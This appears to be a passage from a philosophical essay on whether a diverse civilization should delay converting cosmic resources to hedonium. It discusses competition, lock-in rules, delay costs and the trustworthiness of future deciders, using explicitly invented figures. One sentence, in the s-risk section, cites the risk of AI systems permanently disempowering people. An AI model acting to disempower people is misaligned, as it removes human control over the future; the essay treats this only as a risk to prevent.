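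Assadi gives a way to estimate a minimum for *s*. He names three things that could hold competition back: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. If all three are missing, it is hard to see what else would hold competition back, so the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three are missing. With invented figures of 60% for no world government, 50% for no strong coordination given that, and 50% for no defensive advantage given both, the minimum is 15%, and waiting is worth at most 86.5 points. Assadi does not defend any particular figure, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of the three will arrive.

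However, the example overstates how much competition weakens the case for waiting. A civilization that could convert everything now would already have to control all its members, and it could use that control to stop them from racing one another. If rivals are too independent for anyone to restrain, nobody has the option worth 64 points either.

While the race lasts, competition blocks partial conversion too, because a group that builds hedonium falls behind. Carl Shulman and later Paul Christiano suggested that a group with uncompetitive values could get around this by expanding as ruthlessly as its rivals and living by those values only once it was safe from attack. Assadi compares that safety to that of hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, which farmers could not reach until they had good enough ships. The strategy requires people to forgo what they want for an extremely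 long time and still want it at the end.

### People who no longer want to

Competition can change what people value as well as who survives. Assadi notes that if it changes their values, a later generation that stops the competition and chooses freely will still choose according to values the competition has shaped.

A peaceful civilization could drift as well. The forum essay *The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that war, trade and scarcity have punished people who misunderstand the world, and that a civilization without these pressures would lose a check on its thinking. Ideas would then spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good or shame those who disagree. If the economy stopped growing, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments as weapons. The essay deliberately attacks a harsh version of the long reflection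 that forbids growth, and admits that MacAskill may not have meant this, but its worry applies to any society that stays comfortable for long enough.

One commenter on the essay suggests that people often become dedicated altruists out of something like desperation about the state of the world. Fewer might do so in a safe and prosperous civilization, where nothing would seem so urgent. Such a civilization might correctly conclude that bliss is best and still contain hardly anyone willing to give up a galaxy for it.

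Drift and learning can be hard to tell apart from outside. People who reject conversion after hearing the best case for it have used the option, but they lose it if they forget why anyone wanted to convert. If everyone forgets, neither full nor partial conversion is still possible, even if the law allows both.

Variety gives some protection against everyone losing interest in conversion. If twenty isolated communities each have a 90% chance of losing interest, the chance that at least one keeps it is about 88%. On average, though, only a tenth of the resources would belong to communities that still wanted to convert, and waiting would be worth 56.8 points, less than converting now. Those few communities would have to persuade the others or trade with them.

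### The lock-in paradox

Competition and drift both give a civilization reasons to adopt rules that protect variety. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that such rules must themselves last. He calls this the lock-in paradox, because people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. If they left everything to cultural evolution, he argues, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress the rest.

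He suggests free speech, fairly free migration, political experiments and strong discouragement of lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. He also considers international norms or laws to keep any one country from becoming too populous, which he compares to the rules that stop a company from dominating a market.

The population limit is a serious problem for premise 2. A rule that prevents any outlook from dominating would also prevent full conversion, even if everyone had come to share one outlook for good reasons.

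*The long reflection as the great stagnation* criticizes the comparison with companies and notes that antitrust law forbids only certain unfair ways of becoming a monopoly. A firm that wins its customers with a better product may keep them. By analogy, a civilization could forbid conquest, fraud and brainwashing while letting any outlook grow by persuasion, which would keep the path to conversion open. The essay adds that a population cap would work against MacAskill's own hope that migration will show which societies people prefer, because people can't move to a society that is full.

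Rules about methods don't stop a group from taking over peacefully by having more children or settling more stars. A civilization that fears selection will want limits on how large groups can grow, and one that wants to be able to convert will want a way to lift those limits. It is hard to decide how many people must agree before the limits are lifted.

Suppose ten blocs vote on conversion, and each has a 5% chance of objecting even when conversion is right. If any bloc can veto the change, it has about a 60% chance of passing, and waiting is worth 80.7 points. If eight votes are enough, it has about a 99% chance of passing, and waiting is worth 99.4 points. But the lower threshold also makes a mistaken conversion easier, and it lets eight blocs decide what happens to the other two blocs' shares. Amending the rules by a large majority and letting dissenters keep their own shares would avoid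 most of this injustice.

Schliesser doubts that MacAskill has thought enough about institutions. In an earlier post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he argues that anyone who values cultural plasticity should study the practices and institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse, and that people can hold many different values without permanent war. In his later post he adds that accepting deep moral disagreement differs from preserving many values, because it means tolerating people who are closed-minded and dislike moral experiments. A civilization that protected only open-minded communities would already have decided much of the question it claimed to leave open.

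### Hanson's case against the long reflection

Robin Hanson thinks that any rules strong enough to hold such a situation in place would be dangerous. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they add up to changes that could be reversed only with enormous effort. To prevent this for centuries, a civilization would have to control far more than bombs and pandemics, and Hanson thinks coordination on that scale could fairly be called "world government".

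Hanson also worries that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to debating values would get used to it, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, but he rejects doing so wholesale.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book, Hanson applies the lock-in paradox to MacAskill's own proposals. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge a lot faster if people gave central organizations the power to regulate competition. He says MacAskill does not consider this risk in his preferred regulations.

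*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* describes the problem these organizations would face. A group that believed the first settlers would win the galaxy might find it rational to break the pause. The more likely others were to break it, the less anyone could expect to gain by keeping to it, so each group's suspicion would increase the others'. The essay concludes that everyone would know the reflection had no chance of being completed. This goes too far, because trust also reinforces itself when people who expect the pause to last have less reason to break it. Still, that trust would be hard to maintain for what the essay counts as 500 generations.

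Magnus Vinding, who writes about ethics and reducing suffering, doubts that a long reflection is feasible for a similar reason. It would seem to require strong limits on voluntary actions that depart from the ideal of reflection, and he suspects that people who expect to set one up overestimate their control. He thinks civilization will probably follow its immediate interests instead. Even under the right conditions, he sees no guarantee that people would agree on a way forward. He concludes that nothing can substitute for reflecting now, and that resources spent preparing for a long reflection could go to more urgent problems.

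### How strong the replies are

The most natural reply is that light rules may be enough. Like Hanson, Ord fears a world with a single point of control, which he thinks could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that it would be better to have only the binding international constraints needed to keep actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. Other defenders would allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle.

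Hanson has a good answer to this last suggestion. If one ignores cost, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible, so the rule would forbid almost nothing. The economists' definition of irreversibility also depends on cost, which supports him.

But the argument for variety first doesn't require a ban on all irreversible change. A civilization can still be able to convert after languages die and religions split. It needs unspent resources, knowledge of how to convert, people who still take the possibility seriously, and protection from anyone who would seize everything in the meantime. Rules that secure these things would be much less restrictive than those Hanson describes, though considerably more restrictive than Ord's minimum, which would prevent catastrophes but not a slow takeover by the fastest settlers.

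Even light rules need some way to detect cheating. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement, and describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard it is to trust them. Contestants had to write nuclear inspection code that looked honest to expert readers but would approve fake weapons. The winner's program changed the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A more rigorous programming language might have prevented this trick, but it would not prevent every misunderstanding about what the code was supposed to do.

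Another reply is that people tolerate stasis better than Hanson suggests. For most of human history, societies changed very slowly compared with the last 250 years, and many political movements still resist change. If so, a long pause is more feasible, but it is also more likely never to end.

Some of Hanson's critics say he simply judges futures by different values. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human brains that copy themselves in huge numbers and compete for work, and many readers see little they care about in that world. Hanson has replied that it contains a great deal he values, probably more than ours does, and that he would prefer an unconstrained version of it to an eternal long reflection. This difference in values explains why he fears unregulated competition less than Ord or MacAskill do, but it has no bearing on his claims about vetoes or world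 government.

Critics also say that even endless reflection would be better than what might happen without it. In the example, staying diverse forever is worth 52 points, while a universe of expanders is worth only 10. Someone who expects unchecked competition should therefore accept the risk that the reflection never ends. But a civilization that could convert now would get 64 points, so this reply does not answer a confident hedonist.

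### Pluralism that keeps the option

Whether a civilization can still convert depends much more on who controls the resources and whether anyone can change the rules than on how many cultures it contains.

| Kind of diverse civilization | Full conversion | Partial conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Owners free to convert or trade their own shares | Only if all agree | Yes |
| Settlements too distant to decide together | Only if each reaches the same conclusion | Yes |
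| Rivals in an unchecked race to expand | Only by conquest | Not until the race is over |
| Groups under a permanent limit on size | No | Up to the limit |
| A contented society where anyone can veto a major change | No | Only if local projects escape the veto |

A civilization of free owners or distant settlements keeps most of the option to convert later. An unchecked race looks diverse at the start, and a society in which many groups hold vetoes may look diverse forever, but neither can be relied on to act on what it learns. A permanent limit on the size of groups falls in between. If no group could hold more than a tenth of the resources, the civilization could still convert nearly everything if ten groups separately chose to. It could not if everyone who shared an outlook counted as one group.

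Premise 2 is therefore best defended as a weaker claim, that a diverse civilization could later convert most of its resources. If communities that would never agree to convert hold 5% of all resources, the civilization gets 96 points instead of 100 when bliss is best, and waiting is worth 97.6. Schliesser's closed-minded communities would lower the value of waiting by only 2.4 points, and no one would have to be forced to convert.

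MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open, and rules with an expiry date would partly address Hanson's worry that reflection would never end. But ambitious groups would know the date in advance and could prepare to conquer others as soon as the rules lapsed. A rule that lapses unless a large majority renews it has the same problem whenever the vote looks close. A safer design would ban conquest permanently and set an expiry date only for the limits that stop people from converting what they own.

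## What delay costs

While a rule keeps a civilization undecided, its resources can't be put to their best use. Premise 5 is that this loss is small. With perfect learning, the civilization in the example does better to wait as long as delay loses less than 36% of the total value, so the premise depends on how long it takes to lose that much. Physical waste alone would take hundreds of millions of years. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year would reduce the expected value by 36% in about 446 years.

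### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted the people whom unused energy could support. He restricted the count to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, and relied on three rough estimates:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- Computers built around a single star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating a realistic environment for it would add little.

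Together, the supercluster's stars could power 10⁵⁵ operations per second, enough for 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also estimated the loss for readers who doubt that a person could live in a computer. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³, and every second of delay would still lose more than 10¹³ lives.

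These losses are a small share of the lives the future could hold, so they are a weaker argument for haste than they first seem. Suppose the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives per century for a billion years, or ten million centuries, for a total of 10⁴⁵ lives. A delay of 10,000 years loses 10⁴⁰ of them, or 0.001%. A disaster that ends civilization loses all of them, so lowering the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point saves as many lives, on average, as 10 million years of delay would lose. Bostrom said "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years rather than one billion.

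The estimates of stars and computing power don't affect this exchange rate, because they multiply the loss from delay and the total at stake equally. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, whom Bostrom cites, put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives per century, a hundred million times higher, but his figure gives the same rate. The rate depends on the assumption that the resources will last for billions of years and be about as useful late as early. If a civilization could use its stars only for the next 10,000 years, one century of delay would lose 1% of the total, and 36 centuries would use up the whole margin in the example.

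At 10 million years of delay per percentage point, the 36-point margin would last 360 million years. MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate would use about 0.003% of it.

### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Waiting also reduces how far a civilization can ever travel. Ord (2021) explains why in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group. Beyond it, the space between groups of galaxies is expanding faster and faster. A light ray that leaves today will pass fewer and fewer groups each year because the gaps ahead of it keep widening. Even with unlimited time, it will only reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years, a boundary cosmologists call the event horizon.

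We can see galaxies far beyond the boundary because the light we receive from them left long ago, when they were closer. Ord calculates that we could ever affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe. Davis (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, puts the galaxies now crossing the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning their light has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength on the way here. Ord notes that galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light-years away are receding faster than light, but light we send now can still reach those somewhat beyond that distance.

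Each year the radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light-year, and about three galaxies leave it for good. This is a loss of thousands of stars every second, but only about one part in five billion of the galaxies within reach. Ord gives the losses for longer delays:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
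| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 of the Local Group |

Based on the rate at which the reachable radius shrinks, a delay of roughly two and a half billion years would put 36% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The share lost is nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, although slower craft can reach far fewer galaxies to begin with. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization could reach only a thousandth as many as at the speed of light.

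Ord therefore sees no reason to rush. He says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of a successful launch or the quality of what people did on arrival by even one part in five billion. Speed is especially valuable because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. If engineers used the time to raise the speed of their craft from 50% to 51% of the speed of light, they would gain about 6% more volume, as much as 300 million years of delay would lose.

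Galaxies that cross the cosmic event horizon become permanently unreachable, so waiting also causes irreversible losses. But these losses come from leaving late, and a civilization that claimed galaxies early and left them unused while it decided would avoid most of them.

The calculation assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Davis describes this as the leading hypothesis, and Ord wrote in 2021 that measurements agreed with it to within about 10%. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no fixed limit on the number of galaxies within reach, and this loss from delay would largely disappear. If dark energy grew denser, the expansion could tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms at a definite date, leaving a civilization less time for everything, including deliberation.

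### Starlight that nobody uses

Stars also burn while people deliberate. How much energy is lost depends on whether a civilization can get energy only from starlight or from matter more generally. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star converts less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its whole life. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off about 5.7% of its mass as light, according to Ord, so a civilization that could drop dead stars into black holes would get roughly eighty times as much energy from them as they ever produced by shining. The light that escaped before it arrived would therefore be a small loss.

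A civilization that depended on starlight would lose more, though still slowly. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so ten million years of delay wastes about 0.1% of its light. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, and new stars will keep forming for at least a trillion. Some matter is lost too. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the mass that forms stars ends up in black holes, where it can't be used as building material, though some of its energy may be recoverable.

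### Other civilizations

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have settled it first. The physicist S. Jay Olson has modeled this competition. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), he treats expanding civilizations like the bubbles that form when a material changes phase, which appear at scattered points and grow until they meet. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), he assumes spacecraft that copy themselves in each galaxy within one thousand to ten thousand years and then coast for millions of years to the next, so the founders would have to build only the first craft. He expects the nearest such civilization to be perhaps around a billion light-years away. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*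 (2016), he finds that almost any plausible sighting of one would mean a limit on our own later expansion.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, think the competition may be closer. They assume life had to get past several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes *n* such steps in time grows as the *n*th power of the time available, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most advanced life should then appear long after our time, around small stars that last trillions of years, which would make humans strangely early.

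Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so nobody can arise later and find it empty. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. On this account, we don't see them because they spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they reach a place soon after their light does.

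The estimate depends heavily on one observation, the date when humans appeared. If planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable, as other researchers have suggested, then humans are not especially early and the universe may have no such deadline. Hanson and colleagues reply that those researchers implicitly assume advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's, but we know of no other advanced life that could settle the question.

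Suppose neighbours on every side would reach our home in 200 million years if we never left it, and that everyone spreads at the same constant speed. If we set out today, we would meet them halfway, but any delay lets them cover part of the distance unopposed. Waiting ten thousand years would lose us about 0.015% of the territory we would otherwise have had, and waiting a million years about 1.5%, some 75 times the loss from cosmic expansion over the same period. The loss would reach 36% after about 28 million years, or after about 276 million if the neighbours would take 2 billion years to reach us.

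Losing some of this territory to another civilization might not matter morally. A hedonist would not mind if the neighbours filled their galaxies with bliss, and someone who values variety might prefer two independent civilizations to one, but neither can count on having such neighbours.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a patient civilization would gain enormously from delay. They rely on Landauer's principle, that the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Reversible computing can avoid most erasures, but computers still have to erase bits to correct errors and free up memory.

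The cosmic background radiation, the coldest natural surroundings available, is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will become colder than the faint radiation from the cosmic event horizon, at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the surroundings will stop getting colder. A joule used then would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. By this reckoning, converting the Earth's mass to energy and using it then would power more computation than doing the same with the whole observable universe today.

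Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest that advanced civilizations would expand, secure their matter and then aestivate, as some animals do through a hot summer. They offer this as an explanation for why we see no aliens. In practice the gain would be smaller, because at the lowest temperature a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero more realistic, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. Waiting until then would still multiply the computation a civilization could do by about 270 million.

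If this were correct, even a civilization certain that hedonism is true should wait hundreds of billions of years before switching on its blissful computers. It would lose nothing by deliberating while it waited, as long as it had first collected its matter and kept it safe.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the premise that a computer has to release its waste heat into the background radiation. Erasing bits uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy, or disorder, falls short of its maximum. Two bodies at different temperatures have some negentropy, because heat flowing from the hotter one to the colder one can drive an engine. The engine can power the erasure of bits and move the resulting entropy into the colder body until the two reach the same temperature. One bit of negentropy is enough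 to erase one bit at any temperature, so a civilization gains nothing by waiting.

Today's universe is full of things at different temperatures. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait for the universe to cool unless it already controls all the matter it can reach and has used up that matter's usable energy. Even then, it could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated container and exploit the temperature difference between that radiation and its other stores. They add that the cooling of the universe is a reason to take control of matter early, including matter that looks useless. Their reasoning applies as much to a galaxy-sized art project as to a computer.

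They warn that their own model is crude, and that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation could undermine both sides' conclusions. But their objection removes the main reason to expect a 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting. Energy that a civilization has safely stored is worth as much later as now, so by waiting it loses only the energy it fails to store.

### The yearly chance of disaster

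By Bostrom's exchange rate, a loss of safety matters far more than the starlight that goes unused during a delay. This favours waiting if it makes a civilization safer, but counts heavily against waiting if it prolongs a period of danger.

To add this danger to the example, suppose the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year and a disaster destroys everything. The chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ, so waiting *t* years with perfect learning is worth 100 × (1 − *h*)ᵗ. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, this falls to 64, the value of converting at the start, after about 446 years. At 0.01% a year, the fall takes about 4,460 years. These hazard rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real one. The table lists them beside the physical losses.

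| Source of loss | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years | Time to lose 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused resources, on Bostrom's ratio | 0.001% | 0.1% | 360 million years |
| Galaxies crossing the event horizon | 0.0002% | 0.02% | about 2.5 billion years |
| Neighbours 200 million years away | 0.015% | 1.5% | 28 million years |
| Hazard of one in a million per year | 1% | 63% | 446,000 years |
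| Hazard of 0.01% per year | 63% | nearly all | 4,460 years |
| Hazard of 0.1% per year | nearly all | nearly all | 446 years |

A hazard of 0.1% per year is five million times the rate at which galaxies become unreachable. Even with perfect learning, MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate would be worthwhile only if the hazard were below about one in 22,000 per year. A million years of reflection would require a hazard below about one in 2.2 million per year.

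Waiting loses its advantage even sooner if reflection is less reliable. If reflection is right 80% of the time, waiting is initially worth 83.2 points, and a hazard of 0.1% a year erases its advantage in about 262 years. If reflection is right 70% of the time, the same hazard erases it in about 156 years.

Waiting remains the better choice for longer if a disaster would leave something of value behind. In the earlier calculation, a race that ended in a universe of pure expanders was worth 10 points, whichever theory was true. If the disaster is that outcome rather than total destruction, waiting is better for up to 511 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year. If the disaster only froze the civilization in its present variety, worth 52 points on average, waiting would be better for nearly 1,400 years at the same hazard.

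All of these calculations attribute the whole hazard to waiting, which is correct only if conversion would end the danger. Conversion might end wars between factions, because no factions would remain, but it would not stop an exploding star or hostile neighbours already on their way. Suppose a civilization has a 37% chance of surviving a dangerous first thousand years, whether or not it converts. Nearly all the value lies in the billions of years afterwards, so waiting is worth about 37 points and converting now about 24. The danger reduces both values by the same proportion, so waiting is still the better choice.

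Assuming a constant hazard may also be too pessimistic. Ord argues that a civilization with independent settlements on many planets and in many galaxies would be much harder to destroy, just as a species usually outlives any of its members. Wars and ideologies could still spread between settlements until the expansion of space cut them off from each other. Sandberg and colleagues also expect mature civilizations to have minimized their risk of extinction.

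If the hazard falls fast enough, a civilization can wait indefinitely. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century. The total chance of disaster over all future centuries is then about 18%, and the value of waiting never falls below about 82 points. If it starts at 0.25% and halves at the same rate, the total is about 39%, and a long wait is worse than converting now. Dispersal makes a civilization safer but also makes it harder to convert everything later, so gaining safety this way weakens premise 2.

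Uncertainty about the hazard rate has a similar effect to a falling rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% a year or zero. A civilization that used the average rate, 0.05%, would conclude that it could wait about 892 years. But a civilization that has survived for centuries has evidence that the rate is zero. The correct calculation averages the chances of survival instead of the rates, and it allows a wait of about 1,270 years.

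### For whom delay is expensive

The figures so far give every life equal weight, no matter when it is lived or who lives it. People who reject this assumption estimate the loss from delay differently.

Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, which limits our main obligations to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short existing lives. He put the loss at an average of 40 years for each of the six billion people alive when he wrote, which is terrible but on the same scale as poverty or disease. The view doesn't count people who might have lived in the Virgo Supercluster, so it excludes the loss of 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

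However, some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space if medicine learned to stop ageing. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to give this a probability below 1%, given how badly people have forecast technology. If each survivor could gain perhaps billions of subjective years of life with greatly expanded abilities, even a 1% chance would be worth a great deal. Someone who held this view would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, and would want technology to arrive quickly. A total utilitarian would not face this dilemma, because she would always put safety first.

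The person-affecting view gives a reason to hurry medicine, but little reason to hurry conversion to hedonium. Hedonium would do nothing for people alive now unless some of them chose to become part of it, and the minds it would create are only possible people until someone makes them. In the example, almost all of the 100 points for a universe of bliss go to such minds. On this view, a 120-year pause would do great harm if it held up treatments for ageing, because nearly everyone now alive would die during it. Ord's version of the long reflection, which would delay only radical steps, would harm the living much less, provided that better medicine did not depend on those steps.

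Other people value the same good less the later it comes. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year treats delay like a hazard of 1% a year, so only 44 years of delay would use up the 36% margin. Bostrom says that his case against waste survives some discounting. But a 1% rate also reduces how much there is to gain, because a life a thousand years from now counts for about 0.004% of a life today, and settling even our own galaxy would take far longer. Someone who applied this rate consistently would care about what conversion could achieve around our own sun in the next few centuries, and hardly at all about other galaxies.

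Most utilitarians think it wrong to discount wellbeing merely because it comes later. Sandberg and colleagues mention the related argument that discounting makes sense for the prices of goods but not for value itself. They also suggest that a civilization able to pause its minds might measure a delay by how long it felt, so that a trillion years of sleep would count as no time. This does not help a civilization that is waiting in order to deliberate, because its members have to stay awake to do so.

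The loss from delay also depends on which of the example's two theories is true. The earlier tables subtracted the same share of value under both, which is right if the loss comes from a disaster, or from a civilization staying at home and leaving everything else unused. But a diverse civilization could spread out and live well while it deliberated. If variety is best, it would already have the best outcome and lose nothing by waiting. If bliss is best, it would get a fifth of the possible value from the resources it used in the meantime.

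Let *w* be the share of resources the civilization uses up in this way before it decides. Waiting with perfect learning is then worth 0.6 × (100 − 80*w*) + 0.4 × 100 = 100 − 48*w*. This stays above 64 until *w* reaches 75%, about twice the share the civilization could lose outright before the value of waiting fell to 64. Someone certain of hedonism still loses 80 points for every 100 points' worth of resources used this way and gains nothing from the learning.

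## Who would be trusted to decide later

Suppose the civilization has waited, learned which theory is true, and kept both its galaxies and its ability to convert. It gets the 100 points only if whoever is in charge by then acts on what people have learned. A ruling family, for example, could know that bliss is best and still keep the stars for its own estates. Premise 6 is that such people will not be in charge. Critics have already attacked a similar premise in a debate about human extinction.

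### The option to stop

Defenders of human survival sometimes argue that our descendants can always decide to stop, or to stay on Earth, whereas nobody can undo extinction. A passage quoted in a discussion of *The expected value of the long-term future* says that "sufficiently unbiased descendants" could end existence if it turned out to be a harm, and critics focus on the condition that they be sufficiently unbiased.

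Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that later people could call off the settlement of space for moral reasons only if they had good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness to resist strong economic incentives. These people would also have to ensure that no group set out. A little progress on each of these would not be enough. But people who met this standard would probably have settled space fairly decently anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who would never use the option to call off settlement.

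Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up numbers. They imagine someone who thinks ideal reflection would be equally likely to lead her to a view concerned mainly with preventing bad things or to a balanced view that also values creating good ones. She also thinks good and indifferent actors are equally likely to control the future. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

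| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| View focused on preventing harm | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. If good actors can call off a harmful settlement, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5 points. If indifferent actors also called off every harmful settlement, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. More than nine-tenths of the option's potential value therefore depends on indifferent actors, who would not use it.

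Lukas Gloor makes the same criticism in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). He was answering people who thought that even a 1% to 20% credence in views that prize very good futures was enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. He replies that leaving the moral question to later generations ensures that people act on a concern for suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". He still thinks option value makes survival quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so, because later people will know more and even careful ones would have some harm left to prevent.

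S-risks, or suffering risks, are possible events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that they tend to happen in futures that ordinary human values no longer guide, either because settlers scattered before reflecting together or because AI systems permanently disempowered people. Someone who wants to protect humanity's options therefore has reason to prevent that loss of control as well as extinction.

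*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects these three criticisms. One reader thinks that even a reflective future under human control could be terrible, because people might accept enormous suffering for some greater good, or endorse harsh retribution. This reader trusts the option value argument most when a person is keeping her own options open, since humanity as a whole may choose very differently from her. Another reader objected that the title could lead people to believe that keeping options open never works, when the criticism is about preventing extinction.

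### What carries over to conversion

Here too, an option has no value if the people who hold it ignore what they learn, and it can even have negative value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to refrain from settling space is very unlikely to do harm, because people who refrained out of altruism would hardly do so in exactly the cases where settlement was good. They add that options in general can be harmful if later people have worse values or judgement. The option to convert is much more dangerous than the option to refrain, because it includes the power to rebuild nearly everything.

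The objection that the option helps only where it is least needed does not apply to the option to convert later. Calling off settlement limits damage, and good people would do little damage anyway, so that option saves them only 10 points in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's table. Conversion offers a large gain, and good people would lose as much as anyone if they could not convert. If bliss is best, a diverse civilization of entirely trustworthy people gets 20 points without the option to convert and 100 with it.

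Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think option value is greater when a person is unsure about morality than when they are unsure whether later people will be altruistic. The doubt in the example is entirely moral, which favours waiting. Stopping settlement requires everyone's restraint, but a trustworthy minority could convert its own share if the rules allow partial conversion. Protecting that share is harder, because a single group that seizes the rest can take it too.

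The two arguments also differ in what happens if people give up the option. In the extinction debate, the alternative is that humanity dies out, which requires no wise person and leaves no future rulers to misuse anything. In the conversion debate, the alternative is that somebody converts the galaxies into hedonium now. A convinced hedonist could say that this would also protect the galaxies from later tyrants, since hedonium has no government to overthrow. But somebody has to carry out this vast project faithfully, so she needs trustworthy people at the start.

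### How much trust waiting needs

Let *q* be the probability that whoever decides later acts on what people have learned, and let *B* be the value of the outcome if they don't. With perfect learning and no loss from delay, waiting is worth 100*q* + *B*(1 − *q*). Waiting is better than converting now, which is worth 64, when *q* is greater than (64 − *B*)/(100 − *B*). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for reflection that is right 80% of the time, which makes waiting worth 83.2 points if the decision-maker is certain to act on it. The outcomes and their values are invented.

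| What untrustworthy holders do | Value | Trust needed with perfect learning | Trust needed if reflection is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 52 | 25% | 38% |
| Keep most resources for their own comfort | 30 | 49% | 64% |
| Waste nearly everything | 10 | 60% | 74% |
| Cause suffering as bad as the best future is good | −100 | 82% | 90% |

When the bad outcome is mediocre, waiting is the better choice even if the people who would decide later are slightly more likely than not to ignore what has been learned. When the bad outcome is horrific, waiting is better only if they would act well more than four times in five.

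Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason to expect the milder failures. They picture later people's moral preferences on a scale from parallel to ours, through unrelated, to exactly opposite. Preferences can be unrelated to ours in vastly more ways than they can be opposite, so people whose values drift will probably want things that seem neutral to us. But indifferent people can still do great harm as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Factory farms, for example, exist to supply cheap meat, and the animals suffer although hardly anyone wants them to.

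There are also reasons to take the −100 seriously. DiGiovanni cites research showing that sadism tends to accompany narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so cruel people may be unusually good at gaining power. Gloor worries about near misses, in which an attempt to create as many happy minds as possible instead produces vast numbers of minds that are not reliably happy and sometimes suffer. That risk exists whenever conversion happens. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives the most pessimistic figure, a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduced, even under human or post-human control. That estimate leaves out happiness, so it is of limited use to someone who cares about both happiness and suffering.

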